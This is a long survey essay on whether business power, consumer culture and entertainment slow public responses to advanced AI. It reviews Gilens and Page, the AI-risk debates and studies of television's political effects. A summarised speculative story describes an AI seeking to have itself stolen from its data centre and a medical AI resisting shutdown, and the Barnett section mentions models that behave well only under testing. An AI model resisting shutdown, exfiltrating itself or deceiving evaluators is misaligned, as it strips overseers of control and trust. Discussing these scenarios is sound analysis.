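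Gilens and Page estimated separate influence coefficients for business groups (0.43) and mass-membership groups such as unions (0.24). An individual business group had about as much influence as an individual membership group, but roughly twice as many business groups were active on the average issue. The positions of business groups had almost no correlation with the preferences of economic elites (−0.02). Claims about rule by business are therefore separate from claims about rule by the rich, and only business power matters directly for the argument about AI.

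Groups also put more effort into preventing change than promoting it. When at least one group had taken a position on a change, most of those taking a position opposed it in 55 percent of cases and favoured it in 36 percent. A group that wants delay has the easier task in the United States, where a bill must get through two chambers and past a president. Even when 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time.

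### What the critics found

Journalists reported Gilens and Page's study as proof that the United States is an oligarchy. The main criticism is that average and affluent Americans want nearly the same things, which makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence on policy using regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The correlation between the two groups' preferences is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error.

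Bashir (2015) tested Gilens and Page's method on simulated data in which he had set each group's true influence. When he gave average citizens a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the elites, the method still estimated it as practically zero in over 20 percent of trials. Gilens and Page's near-zero figure for average citizens is therefore much less certain than their wording implied. The simulations don't establish that the true coefficient is near 0.4, since a true value of 0.41 was only about 40 percent as likely as 0.03 to produce the published result. Bashir also notes that the full model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

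Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* (2017) compares how often the rich and the middle class got their way on policy. Majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53 percent) and the middle class 87 times (47 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The near-even score partly reflects how seldom any change passes, so it doesn't establish that the two groups have equal power. The middle opposed change more often in these disputes, so it won more often than the rich when Congress did nothing. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the rich favoured and 26 percent of those that only the middle favoured, compared with about 33 percent of all changes in the data. On these figures, the rich have some advantage, but far less than the headlines suggested.

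In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), the political scientist Peter Enns asks how much it matters whom politicians listen to. He imagines that 72 percent of middle-income people and 60 percent of the rich want more money for schools, while 52 and 40 percent want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on each policy, but both favor school funding more, so a politician who listened only to the rich would still start with the policy middle-income people like best. Enns found that this pattern was common in the data.

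Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that affluent people were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this figure came from 5.1 percent of the data and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Both can be right, because 20 outcomes is a small share of the total, but a single law on taxes or trade can affect millions of people. Gilens's objection also rests on the principle that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no protection when the two groups disagree.

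Gilens's earlier work tried to separate the income groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points. A later paper by Enns (2026), *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this choice creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. In an invented example with four policies, the rich like two of them more than the poor do. Those two have 30 and 60 percent support among the poor, and 40 and 50 percent chances of passing. The other two, which the poor like more than the rich do, have 50 and 80 percent support among the poor, and 20 and 30 percent chances of passing. Within each pair, the policy more popular with the poor is more likely to pass, but across all four, the poor's favourite is less likely to pass than the policy they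 like least.

When Enns simulated a country where rich and poor had equal influence, Gilens's method estimated almost no influence for the poor and three times the true amount for the rich. However, Enns's corrected method also wrongly found influence for the poor in simulations where politicians listened only to the rich. He concludes that the data cannot settle which income group the government follows.

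The data can still be used to compare the public as a whole with organised business, because the two want different things. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. Enns's figures come from a different kind of regression, so they can't be compared with those in the table. They undermine the conclusion that ordinary people have no influence, but the association between business opposition and failed proposals remains. They also reveal little about billionaires, since a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the pay of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California.

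### Whether salience makes governments listen

If Culpepper is right, public opinion should predict policy better on salient issues. Paul Burstein, an American sociologist, reviewed the research in 2003 and found that salience strengthened the effect of opinion, although few studies had measured salience. In 2012, the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with policy on 39 issues across the American states. They found that salience was among the strongest influences on whether a state's policy matched majority opinion, but that policies matched it only about half the time overall.

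In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith studied 2,364 issues over four decades on which the US Chamber of Commerce had declared a position. He treated a Chamber position as a sign that business was united. Smith found that the issues that unite companies also tend to be prominent and partisan, and that even when united, business did well mainly when public opinion and election results had already moved in its favor.

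Gilens and Page describe a study of 98 congressional issues by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, in which the side with more resources, including campaign contributions, lobbying budgets and members, had only a modest tendency to win. Money could still have a large effect on issues too obscure to attract an opponent.

Elections raise public attention on a fixed schedule. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens found that politicians paid some attention to the middle class when an election was near and followed only the well-off in other years, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Really, Truly Doesn't Care About the Middle Class* (2012). Enns's criticism applies to the comparison between income groups. The finding about timing would fit both Culpepper's and Downs's arguments, especially as the policies that politicians adopted under electoral pressure tended to be less durable.

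### What correlations of opinion and policy can miss

Policy can match public opinion without the public having caused it. Politicians and companies try to persuade the public, and if they succeed, voters will ask for what the industry already wanted. An accident can also alarm both voters and legislators, so that opinion predicts a law that officials would have passed anyway. A match between business positions and outcomes doesn't prove business influence either, because a lobby group may prefer to join fights it expects to win.

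Pollsters tend to ask about subjects already in the news, so the 1,779 questions leave out most of quiet politics, where Culpepper expects business to be strongest. They also leave out any issue that, like Gary's smoke, nobody dared to raise. The studies therefore probably underestimate business power. Gilens and Page accept that their results reveal little about whether elites shape the public's preferences.

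How researchers score outcomes also matters. Gilens dropped policies that the government had only partly adopted, so his data can't show when an industry weakened a bill instead of killing it. He counted any change made within four years as a success, whether it took two months or 47. That may be precise enough for tax law, but it is too coarse to measure a delay in the response to advanced AI.

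## Arguments over whether people will react to advanced AI in time

Most theories of consumer culture and business power predate modern AI. Writers on AI risk have a separate debate, much of it in blog posts and forum comments, about whether the public and governments will act in time. Some doubt that anyone will recognise the danger early enough. Others expect people to recognise it but not care, or to find that they can no longer stop it. Their opponents think people usually act when a disaster is approaching and have already begun to act on AI.

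### Waiting for a clear sign

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued that people will wait for a signal that never comes. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with only 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

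Yudkowsky attributes this to "pluralistic ignorance". Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees calm faces and stays put. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people moving because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

He argued that no event would do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across most subjects as well as people can. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could conclude either that machines were becoming intelligent or that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts cannot be relied on to give a warning either. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute where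 Yudkowsky worked, quotes his conclusion that people who wait for agreement will, in the average case, "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which some AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation within 121 years. Others, who were asked about every task, gave the same chance within 44 years. He thought the gap showed that the researchers had no real model of progress and were giving answers that sounded respectable. A commenter suggested that the first group may have chosen a later date to be consistent with the dates they had just given for several individual occupations.

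If Yudkowsky is right, people would be slow to react to AI even without material comfort, advertising or lobbyists, so his theory competes with the claim that business incentives and consumer culture cause the delay.

Events have contradicted part of Yudkowsky's argument. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following summer hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists could now discuss the danger without looking foolish. But experts have continued to disagree about whether it is time to act, as Yudkowsky predicted.

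The smoke experiment is only a rough guide to how the public will react to AI, because its subjects were a few students in a room for a few minutes. Citizens have years to talk to each other about AI, and worried people can learn from polls how many others are worried. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to. Governments could prepare in a similar way by agreeing in advance which AI capabilities will trigger which rules.

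### Disasters that people forget

Even a disaster might not make people respond to advanced AI. In *The next decades might be wild*, Hobbhahn (2022) tells a speculative story in which hackers publish a drug company's AI model in the 2030s. Someone uses the model to make a pathogen and releases it at Dubai's airport, killing about 1,000 people. Legislators pass no major law, and the public forgets the incident after a week. Another AI system tries to found a cult whose members will steal a copy of it from its data centre, and a medical AI resists shutdown until people destroy the building that houses it. These events worry people, but they fade from the news as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s".

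In a story by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, public concern about AI grows but governments don't respond effectively. In the 2020s, voters have more immediate problems with AI, such as scams, and ignore the long-term risks. In the 2030s, they demand regulation, as they did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments fear losing the industry's taxes, so they pass laws that improve their own ratings but achieve little else. Hobbhahn has little confidence in the details.

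His comparison with oil spills is only partly right. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a law within 17 months requiring double hulls on new tankers. After the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months and broke up the agency that regulated it, but Congress passed no comparable law on drilling safety.

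The philosopher Stefan Schubert replied to Hobbhahn that people would be far more frightened by such an AI accident than by an oil spill. They understand oil spills, and one spill doesn't make them expect worse ones. A deadly AI accident would come from a poorly understood technology that was getting stronger every year. Research on risk supports him. The psychologist Paul Slovic observed in 1987 that the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident killed nobody but transformed the nuclear industry, because people took it as a sign of worse to come. A train crash that kills many passengers usually has much less effect.

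### The loop in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Frightened people also need some means of changing what happens. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken those means through a loop between companies, culture and the state:

1. Firms replace people with AI because their competitors do. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power. Employers of people also pay social security contributions and obey minimum-wage laws.
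2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and most households depend on it.
3. Firms use their new wealth to shape culture by advertising, sponsoring events and buying media outlets. Companies that invest heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites.
4. They also use it to influence the state through lobbying and campaign donations. Politicians may favour them even without this, because local prosperity depends on them.
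5. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to please citizens. Automated police and armies make protest easier to suppress.
6. Law and public attitudes then favour replacing more people, which makes the firms richer still.

People could lose economic power without anyone planning it, and prosperity may hide the loss. In the milder version, people have more money than before while their share of economic power shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so workers might have little to complain about while they still had the power to object. Even in a harsher version, where people can't afford necessities, entertainment in virtual worlds could be cheap. This combination of comfort and powerlessness resembles the one Marcuse described.

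The first step needs only ordinary competition, and the second is a forecast about how much work AI can take over. The fifth depends on a comparison with "rentier states", whose governments rely on income from oil or similar sources and so need less from their citizens. The evidence on those states is disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals had not generally made countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that it had harmed democracy since the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. But rentier states need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove even that limit.

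The weakest link is the purchase of influence in steps three and four, because it has to succeed while most people still have votes and wages. Job loss is a direct and visible harm, so a wave of it would hardly be quiet politics. Culpepper's theory predicts that business power would fall just when the loop requires it to grow. The tobacco industry delayed regulation for decades but could not prevent advertising bans and heavy taxes. A delay of that length would matter far more with AI, because if companies replaced most workers in five years, they could finish before losing the political argument.

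Kulveit and colleagues make a good argument against the popular proposal to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would become dependent on the state, and the state would gain economic power over them. This objection is weaker against rules that keep people in important jobs or require human decisions. But those rules reduce income, so companies have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues nonetheless believe people can still intervene.

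### Experts who expect complacency

Elon University asked hundreds of experts how people might adapt to AI and published their essays in March 2026. Imagining the Digital Future's *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience* is a chapter of 15 of these essays. They are opinions from people who chose to respond, and the editors grouped the essays by theme, so the agreement among these 15 that complacency is dangerous doesn't show how common that view is among experts.

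Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company that provides digital tools for clinical research, predicts that most people will respond to AI "with a despondent shrug". She says executives adopted software that ranked job applicants by the words they used, and nobody asked how it worked. The software later turned out to favour people who resembled the hiring managers. The futurist Jamais Cascio expects "enough distracting entertainment" for most people to accept mediocre AI and get on with their lives. As a separate explanation, he notes that the artists, environmentalists and regulators who object have little power.

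Not everyone who warns about complacency thinks it will last. The writer Maggie Jackson calls it the biggest danger of the coming years and blames it on a natural liking for ease and on companies that design products to require no effort. But she says people often adopt a new technology without thinking and become more deliberate later. She sees an early sign of this in universities that are returning to oral and handwritten exams. Cascio also allows that flattering chatbots and "AI girlfriends" could provoke a backlash.

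These essays mostly concern people who let AI do too much of their thinking, which is not the same as being politically passive.

### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert had argued in 2016 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. He called this error "sleepwalk bias". Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a revolution. Some people also predicted that computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits, but programmers fixed the important systems in time.

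Schubert gave two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that forecasters confuse predictions with warnings, so "this will happen unless we act" becomes "this will happen". A warning phrased as a prediction may even be more effective at getting people to act, and the prediction then turns out to be wrong because they did.

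Commenters supplied counterexamples, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. One pointed out that the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, so it is not a good example of people foreseeing a disaster and preventing it. Another noted that humanity has by definition not yet wiped itself out. Its survival so far is therefore weak evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody would be around to record a failure.

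Schubert claimed only that people sleepwalk into disasters less often than forecasters expect, so a list of examples can't settle the question. Settling it would require, as one commenter suggested, collecting a representative sample of past warnings and counting how they turned out. Schubert also distinguished conditions that affect whether people see a disaster in time from those that affect whether they can then act. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about the first kind, and Kulveit and colleagues about the second.

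The Y2K computer bug was unusually easy to get people to act on in time, because it had a fixed date and companies that ignored it risked breaking their own systems. Nobody knows when AI might become catastrophically dangerous, and much of the damage would fall on people other than its makers.

### Barnett's critique of inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett, then an AI forecaster, applied similar reasoning to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), published two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. He thought many stories about AI risk assumed an "inattentive humanity" that would ignore the danger until it was too late, and that recent events had shown this to be false. Governments and scientists had begun to respond even though AI had so far done little harm.

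He gave three reasons to expect more: people often plan ahead and listen to experts, AI would improve visibly over years, and not wanting to die is a natural concern. He estimated a 60–90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements before 2035 for detecting deception in the most powerful models. A deceptive model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards. The rules might require developers to run a model in a simulated world, question it after altering its internal settings, or use another model as a lie detector.

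Matthew Barnett was more worried about bad laws than about inaction. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 had strong support from both parties, but it banned people from breaking digital locks even when they did not intend to copy anything illegally. Some critics say this discouraged research on cryptography. The public could likewise react to AI in time and get rules that do not work. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett described himself as more optimistic about AI than most people in his circle and less likely to support heavy regulation.

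The signs he cited have had mixed fates.

| Sign in 2023 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months | No leading company paused |
| Scientists' statement on extinction | Experts still disagree about the size of the risk |
| Congressional hearing and talk of imminent legislation | Congress had passed no general law on the most capable models by early December 2026 |
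| Biden's executive order | President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| AI safety summit in Britain | More summits followed, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement |

Biden's order required developers of the largest new models to give the government technical information, including safety test results. A president can issue an order without Congress, so the next president could cancel it just as easily. The 2024 Republican platform promised to do so, in an election where most voters were thinking about other things. The episode counts against the claim that people were inattentive to AI in 2023, but it also shows that their attention produced little lasting policy.

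Some of the response survived. Britain's AI Safety Institute continues as the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart also continues under a new name, much as Downs would have predicted for agencies founded during an alarm. The US government returned to the subject in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that the White House issued an order on advanced AI the day before OpenAI proposed its own federal framework, while a Republican and a Democrat in the House were drafting a joint bill. *Check Before Launch*, published the same year by the American think tank Third Way, criticizes regulatory "whiplash" and calls for a mandatory review of the most capable models before release. Even a law requiring that review would fulfil Barnett's forecast only if the review included serious tests for deception.

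Three years without such a rule are only modest evidence against Barnett's forecast. If the chance of one had been the same every year, a forecast of 60–90 percent in November 2023 would have fallen to about 48–81 percent by December 2026. Barnett expected the chance to rise as AI becomes more powerful, in which case the forecast should fall by less.

### Revolt or distraction

A 2023 exchange on LessWrong about mass unemployment shows the same disagreement on a smaller scale. The person who started it had looked forward to AGI for years but lost confidence after ChatGPT came out. They argue that people adapted to cars, television and smartphones because these changes were usually years apart, whereas AI could take away half of all jobs before anyone was ready. They expect crowds to smash data centres and kill researchers, and think severe pressure on governments would begin before unemployment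 reached 30 percent.

One commenter replied that nuclear weapons, climate change and internet surveillance had never caused a revolt. The author answered that none of them had taken away the incomes of hundreds of millions of people at once. Another commenter expected every potential rebel to have a personalised chatbot that could distract them with entertainment and political quarrels, and report any attempt to organise. The author thought that people who had lost their jobs to AI would refuse to use it. Others predicted that governments would spend the gains from AI on far more police, and that automated guns would protect the data centres.

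Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how quickly jobs would disappear. The author concedes that revolt would be much less likely if the losses were gradual and people had decent support, because "we are easily amused and distracted by tech toys and entertainment".

Past unemployment doesn't fit either prediction well. The author says that rates as low as 15 percent have set off severe unrest, but unemployment in Greece and Spain passed 25 percent in 2013. Both countries had large protests, and new parties won many seats, but neither had a revolution. Unemployed people can also give up. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time and no new entertainment to distract them, yet they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics. Marienthal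 was one village in a depression, but it suggests that losing an income can make people passive even without the comforts that critics of consumer culture blame.

### Companies that gain from alarm

James O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that AI companies profit from loud talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at everything. Most of the other arguments in this section assume that the companies would prefer a calm public. In his account, investors may overlook a lack of profits if they believe a firm is building humanity's last invention, which is how he explains Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. A firm that warns of catastrophe can also present itself as the only responsible builder and argue that outsiders should not interfere. Forecasts that AGI is five to 20 years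 away help firms both attract investment and resist interference, because the date is near enough to justify spending and far enough off to postpone accountability.

O'Sullivan argues that alarm itself makes people passive, because they hear that superintelligence is inevitable and too technical for them to judge, and they fall into "learned helplessness". To detect this, researchers would have to ask people whether they think they can influence what happens.

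He is more convincing about investment than about regulation. He objects that Biden's order put its strongest requirements on companies making very large models and did less about surveillance and working conditions. But those companies included the ones whose leaders had been warning about catastrophe, so the warnings led to new obligations for them. Company leaders' motives are also in doubt in their more recent calls for a slowdown, but those calls could be self-serving and still be right about the danger.

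If talk of superintelligence does make people feel helpless, campaigns against the present power of AI companies should attract more support than campaigns about future machines. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes roughly that pattern, with protests against superintelligence drawing limited numbers and anger at AI executives more widespread than safety campaigners seem to realise. Helplessness could explain this, but so could the fact that a billionaire is much easier to picture than a superintelligence.

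## Experiments on entertainment, consumption and warnings about AI

To test whether entertainment makes people passive, researchers need two groups that are alike except that only one got the entertainment. They can assign people to the groups at random, or they can look for a natural experiment, in which an accident of history or geography determines who is in each group. The spread of television created several natural experiments. Researchers have also used random assignment to test the effects of free internet access, consumer language and warnings about AI.

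### Television and contentment

During the Cold War most East Germans could watch West German television, but distance and hills kept the signal out of much of the Dresden district in the south-east. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this difference in reception to estimate how television affected support for the communist government. Their data came from a survey that a state institute for youth research carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. It covered 3,564 people in eight districts, most of them teenagers or young adults. Outside the Dresden district, 65 percent watched West German television every day and 2 percent never did. In the Dresden district, 5 percent watched every day and 64 percent never did.

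A direct comparison of viewers with non-viewers would mislead if people who disliked the government were keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared the regions and scaled up the difference, because living outside Dresden changed the viewing habits of only some people. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of watching = (average support outside Dresden − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching outside Dresden − share watching in Dresden)

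Among people who answered the question, about 98 percent outside Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32 percent in Dresden, a difference of 66 percentage points, or 0.66. If support were 0.14 points higher outside Dresden, the estimated effect of watching would be 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or 0.21 points. This estimate applies only to people who would watch if they could get the signal and would not watch otherwise.

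Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television raised support for the East German system by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, after adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations. They measured support with three questions about belief in Marxism-Leninism, attachment to East Germany and agreement with how the country used political power. A direct comparison of viewers with non-viewers had shown almost no difference. A survey that compares AI users with non-users could also miss a calming effect of AI use.

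The method fails if people in Dresden differed politically for some other reason. Kern and Hainmueller checked housing, pollution, occupations and the results of the 1946 state elections, and found nothing unusual about the district. Few people could have moved to or from the district because of television, since East Germans moved between counties about once in a lifetime. A 1984 survey gave similar results, even when Kern and Hainmueller replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had poor reception. Respondents may have hidden their opinions from a state institute, but that would bias the result only if they did so more in one region than in another.

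West German television might have made East Germans more supportive of their regime by showing them unemployment and crime in the West, or by making their evenings less dull. Watching it raised satisfaction with leisure by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. It also lowered attachment to West Germany by 0.17 points, though this was not quite statistically significant. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that television increased support mainly by offering an escape. The survey fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because more channels would make almost anyone happier with their leisure, whether or not their politics changed.

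Applications to emigrate show what people did, beyond what they told pollsters, and applicants risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted. Within the Dresden district, counties without West German television had 6.03 applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. This comparison covers only 16 counties. Television was also clearly not the only influence, since East Berlin and Schwerin both had good reception, but in 1988 East Berlin had 11.8 applications per 1,000 residents and Schwerin had 2.4.

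After residents of Weissenberg installed an illegal satellite dish, local officials reported that everyone who had applied to leave the country withdrew their application. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. In Marienberg, the postal authorities ordered the removal of a dish that served 4,000 households, and residents who had put up with the dictatorship protested in large numbers to keep their television reception. In August 1988 the country's leaders legalised almost all private use of satellite dishes.

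The Berlin Wall fell nine months after the survey ended. In a later study, summarised by The Monkey Cage (2011), Kern matched counties without West German television to similar counties that had it and compared their protests in 1989. He found no support for the common view that West German broadcasts had spurred the revolution. His result also counts against the idea that television had pacified viewers, because counties with television did not protest noticeably less. The two effects may have cancelled out, since the same channels entertained people and showed them that protests elsewhere were succeeding. In either case, a modest rise in contentment did not stop people from joining a revolution within a year.

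### Television and political engagement

American cities got television in different years during the 1940s and 1950s. The economist Matthew Gentzkow found in 2006 that voter turnout fell where television arrived, enough to account for between a quarter and a half of the total decline since the 1950s. People also read fewer newspapers and knew less about politics. The effect on turnout was largest in congressional elections held without a presidential race, which newspapers covered but television mostly ignored. Gentzkow's explanation is that television took time away from news, which could reduce voting even if people were no more satisfied with the government.

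Italy offers a cleaner test of entertainment's effects, because its state broadcaster already reached almost everyone when commercial networks began. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a national network, later called Mediaset, by taking over local stations and their transmitters. Light entertainment filled 63 percent of its airtime and films 27 percent, and it broadcast no news programmes until 1991. The state broadcaster gave 34 percent of its airtime to news and 22 percent to education. A good Mediaset signal reached about half the population in 1985 and nearly everyone by the end of 1990. Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, in December 1993.

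Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared voting in about 7,500 municipalities. Mediaset had reached richer places first, so they could not simply compare towns with and without it. They calculated how strong the signal would have been in each town if no mountains had stood in the way, and then estimated

vote share = β × actual signal + γ × signal without obstacles + local characteristics + error

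If two neighbouring towns would get equally strong signals on flat ground but one sits behind a hill, the coefficient β measures how their votes differ because of the blocked signal. After the same adjustments, signal strength in 1985 did not predict how towns voted between 1976 and 1992, which makes it more likely that later differences came from television.

A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised Forza Italia's share of the 1994 vote by 0.85 percentage points, and the effect lasted for five elections. The effect is small, but it comes from a head start of only about three years. Durante and colleagues estimate that without entertainment television, Berlusconi's coalition would have lost 18 of the 463 district seats the two main coalitions contested that year.

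Early viewers were no less likely to vote. Turnout was slightly higher in towns with a stronger early signal in all six elections from 1994 to 2013, though only the 2013 difference was statistically significant. But in national election surveys, a signal one standard deviation stronger made people who had been under ten in 1985 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics as adults, with a margin of error of about nine points. It also made them about 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association, and they did worse on a numeracy test. Among people who had been ten or older, Durante and colleagues found no significant fall in political interest or association membership.

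In these results, entertainment made children less engaged as adults but had little effect on the engagement of people who were already adults. An effect that takes 10 or 20 years to reach voters cannot explain a slow response to products that most people first used after 2022, but it could matter for children growing up with chatbots now.

Early viewers were 6 percentage points more likely to agree that politicians only want people's votes, which doesn't fit well with Marcuse's description of a contented public. By 2013, Forza Italia no longer did better in the towns that got Mediaset early, but those towns gave about half a percentage point more of their vote to the Five Star Movement, a new party that attacked the political establishment. Angelucci and De Sio (2023) argue in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* that the network's lasting influence was more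 on values than on politics.

People who were 55 or older in 1985 also moved towards Berlusconi, but for another reason. They had grown attached to his channels, and a stronger early signal made them 17 percentage points more likely to get their news from Mediaset once it began broadcasting bulletins, which favoured him. Entertainment gave the company an audience that it could later reach with a political message. This may be a better warning about AI companies than the idea that amusement makes people stop caring.

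Weaker engagement need not lead to worse government. In a 2009 study of Indonesian villages, the economist Benjamin Olken used mountains in a similar way. He reported that villagers with better television reception took part in fewer social organisations and trusted each other less, but he found no effect on discussion in village meetings or on corruption in a road-building project.

### Information that people could have had

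Television competes with the news for time, but people can also ignore political information when it is free and easy to get. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. Of these, 331 already used tools to get around China's internet censorship. The researchers randomly chose 963 of the other 1,476 to receive a free 18-month subscription to such a tool, which normally cost $25 a month.

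Free access alone changed very little. Of the students who got the tool for bypassing censorship without encouragement to use it, 55 percent activated it. When the researchers gave 100 students a free premium account on a Chinese video service, 86 percent activated the account within a week. Students who regularly used the censorship-bypassing tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and almost none on foreign news.

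Over four months, the researchers encouraged 650 of the students with access to the tool to read foreign news. For the first two months they sent newsletters describing foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from Chinese reports, but students hardly responded. For the next two months they offered $2.50 for each correct answer on four quizzes, with the answers available on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students who had activated the tool then read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

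Students who had received both the tool and the encouragement kept reading after the payments stopped. For the rest of the experiment, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the newspaper's website than students who had received only the tool. Paying subscribers in the United States, by comparison, spent only about 13 minutes a week there. When the free subscription ended, 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew it. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated how useful the information would be, and learned to trust the source by using it.

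Reading foreign news also changed students' opinions. By the end of the experiment, those who received both the tool and the encouragement were more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan graduate study abroad. Chen and Yang combined measures of knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and planned behaviour into one ranking, in which the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. But the students were no more inclined to protest. We can infer little about democracies from this, because protesting in China can lead to prison. About a quarter of the participants dropped out before the final survey, though the rate was similar in all groups.

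The study's full title alludes to Postman's contrast between George Orwell, who feared that governments would ban books, and Aldous Huxley, who feared that nobody would want to read them. Students who got only free access behaved as Huxley feared, but a few small payments were enough to overcome their lack of interest. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", but his own experiment suggests that this is not enough. The newsletters told students where to look and had little effect until students had a reason to read the site.

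Losing a source of entertainment can also lead people to political information. Chen and Yang cite a study by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts of China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Many users got tools to evade censorship so they could keep using Instagram, and then visited other blocked websites for the first time. The protests in Marienberg followed a similar threat to people's entertainment. Both cases fit Jedlička's point about reactance, and they imply that an AI company would take a political risk by abruptly withdrawing a popular product or making it much worse.

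### Addressing people as consumers

Consumer culture might also weaken public action by encouraging people to think of themselves as buyers. *Cuing Consumerism* (Bauer, Wilkie and colleagues, 2012) reported four experiments on this. In one, people who looked at pictures of desirable goods became more materialistic, felt worse and were less interested in social activities. In another, the researchers called the same computer task a "Consumer Reaction Study" for some participants and a "Citizen Reaction Study" for others. The consumer label strengthened people's automatic preference for values connected with getting ahead. In a further experiment, consumer cues made people more competitive.

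The last experiment is closest to the problem of a shared danger. Participants imagined that they and several others depended on a water supply that was running short. Those called "consumers" responded more selfishly than those called "individuals". If this also happens outside the laboratory, companies and governments that talk about "AI consumers" could be making collective action slightly harder. But the shortage was imaginary, and the researchers measured the effect soon after people saw the word "consumer", so the experiment doesn't show that hearing the word every day makes someone a less active citizen.

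Later evidence is mixed. *Materialistic cues make us miserable* (Moldes and Ku, 2020) pooled experiments on materialistic cues and found that they harmed well-being. The harm may be greater for people's relationships with others than for how they judge themselves. *The Bright Side to Cuing Consumerism* (Whelan and Hingston, 2016) reported that consumer cues made people who had grown up in poorer households more helpful to others. The effect may therefore depend on who sees the cue, and could even reverse.

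Larger experiments on a similar cue give more reason for caution. In 2013 Eugene Caruso and colleagues reported that people who saw a faint picture of banknotes became more willing to defend the existing social system. Such an effect, if real, would support the idea that everyday reminders of money and shopping make people accept their society as it is. Their first experiment had only 30 participants. When a group of laboratories repeated it with more than 6,000 people for the Many Labs project, they did not find the effect. Bauer and colleagues used different cues and measured different outcomes, so this result doesn't refute their findings, but those findings need a replication on that scale before anyone uses them to explain politics.

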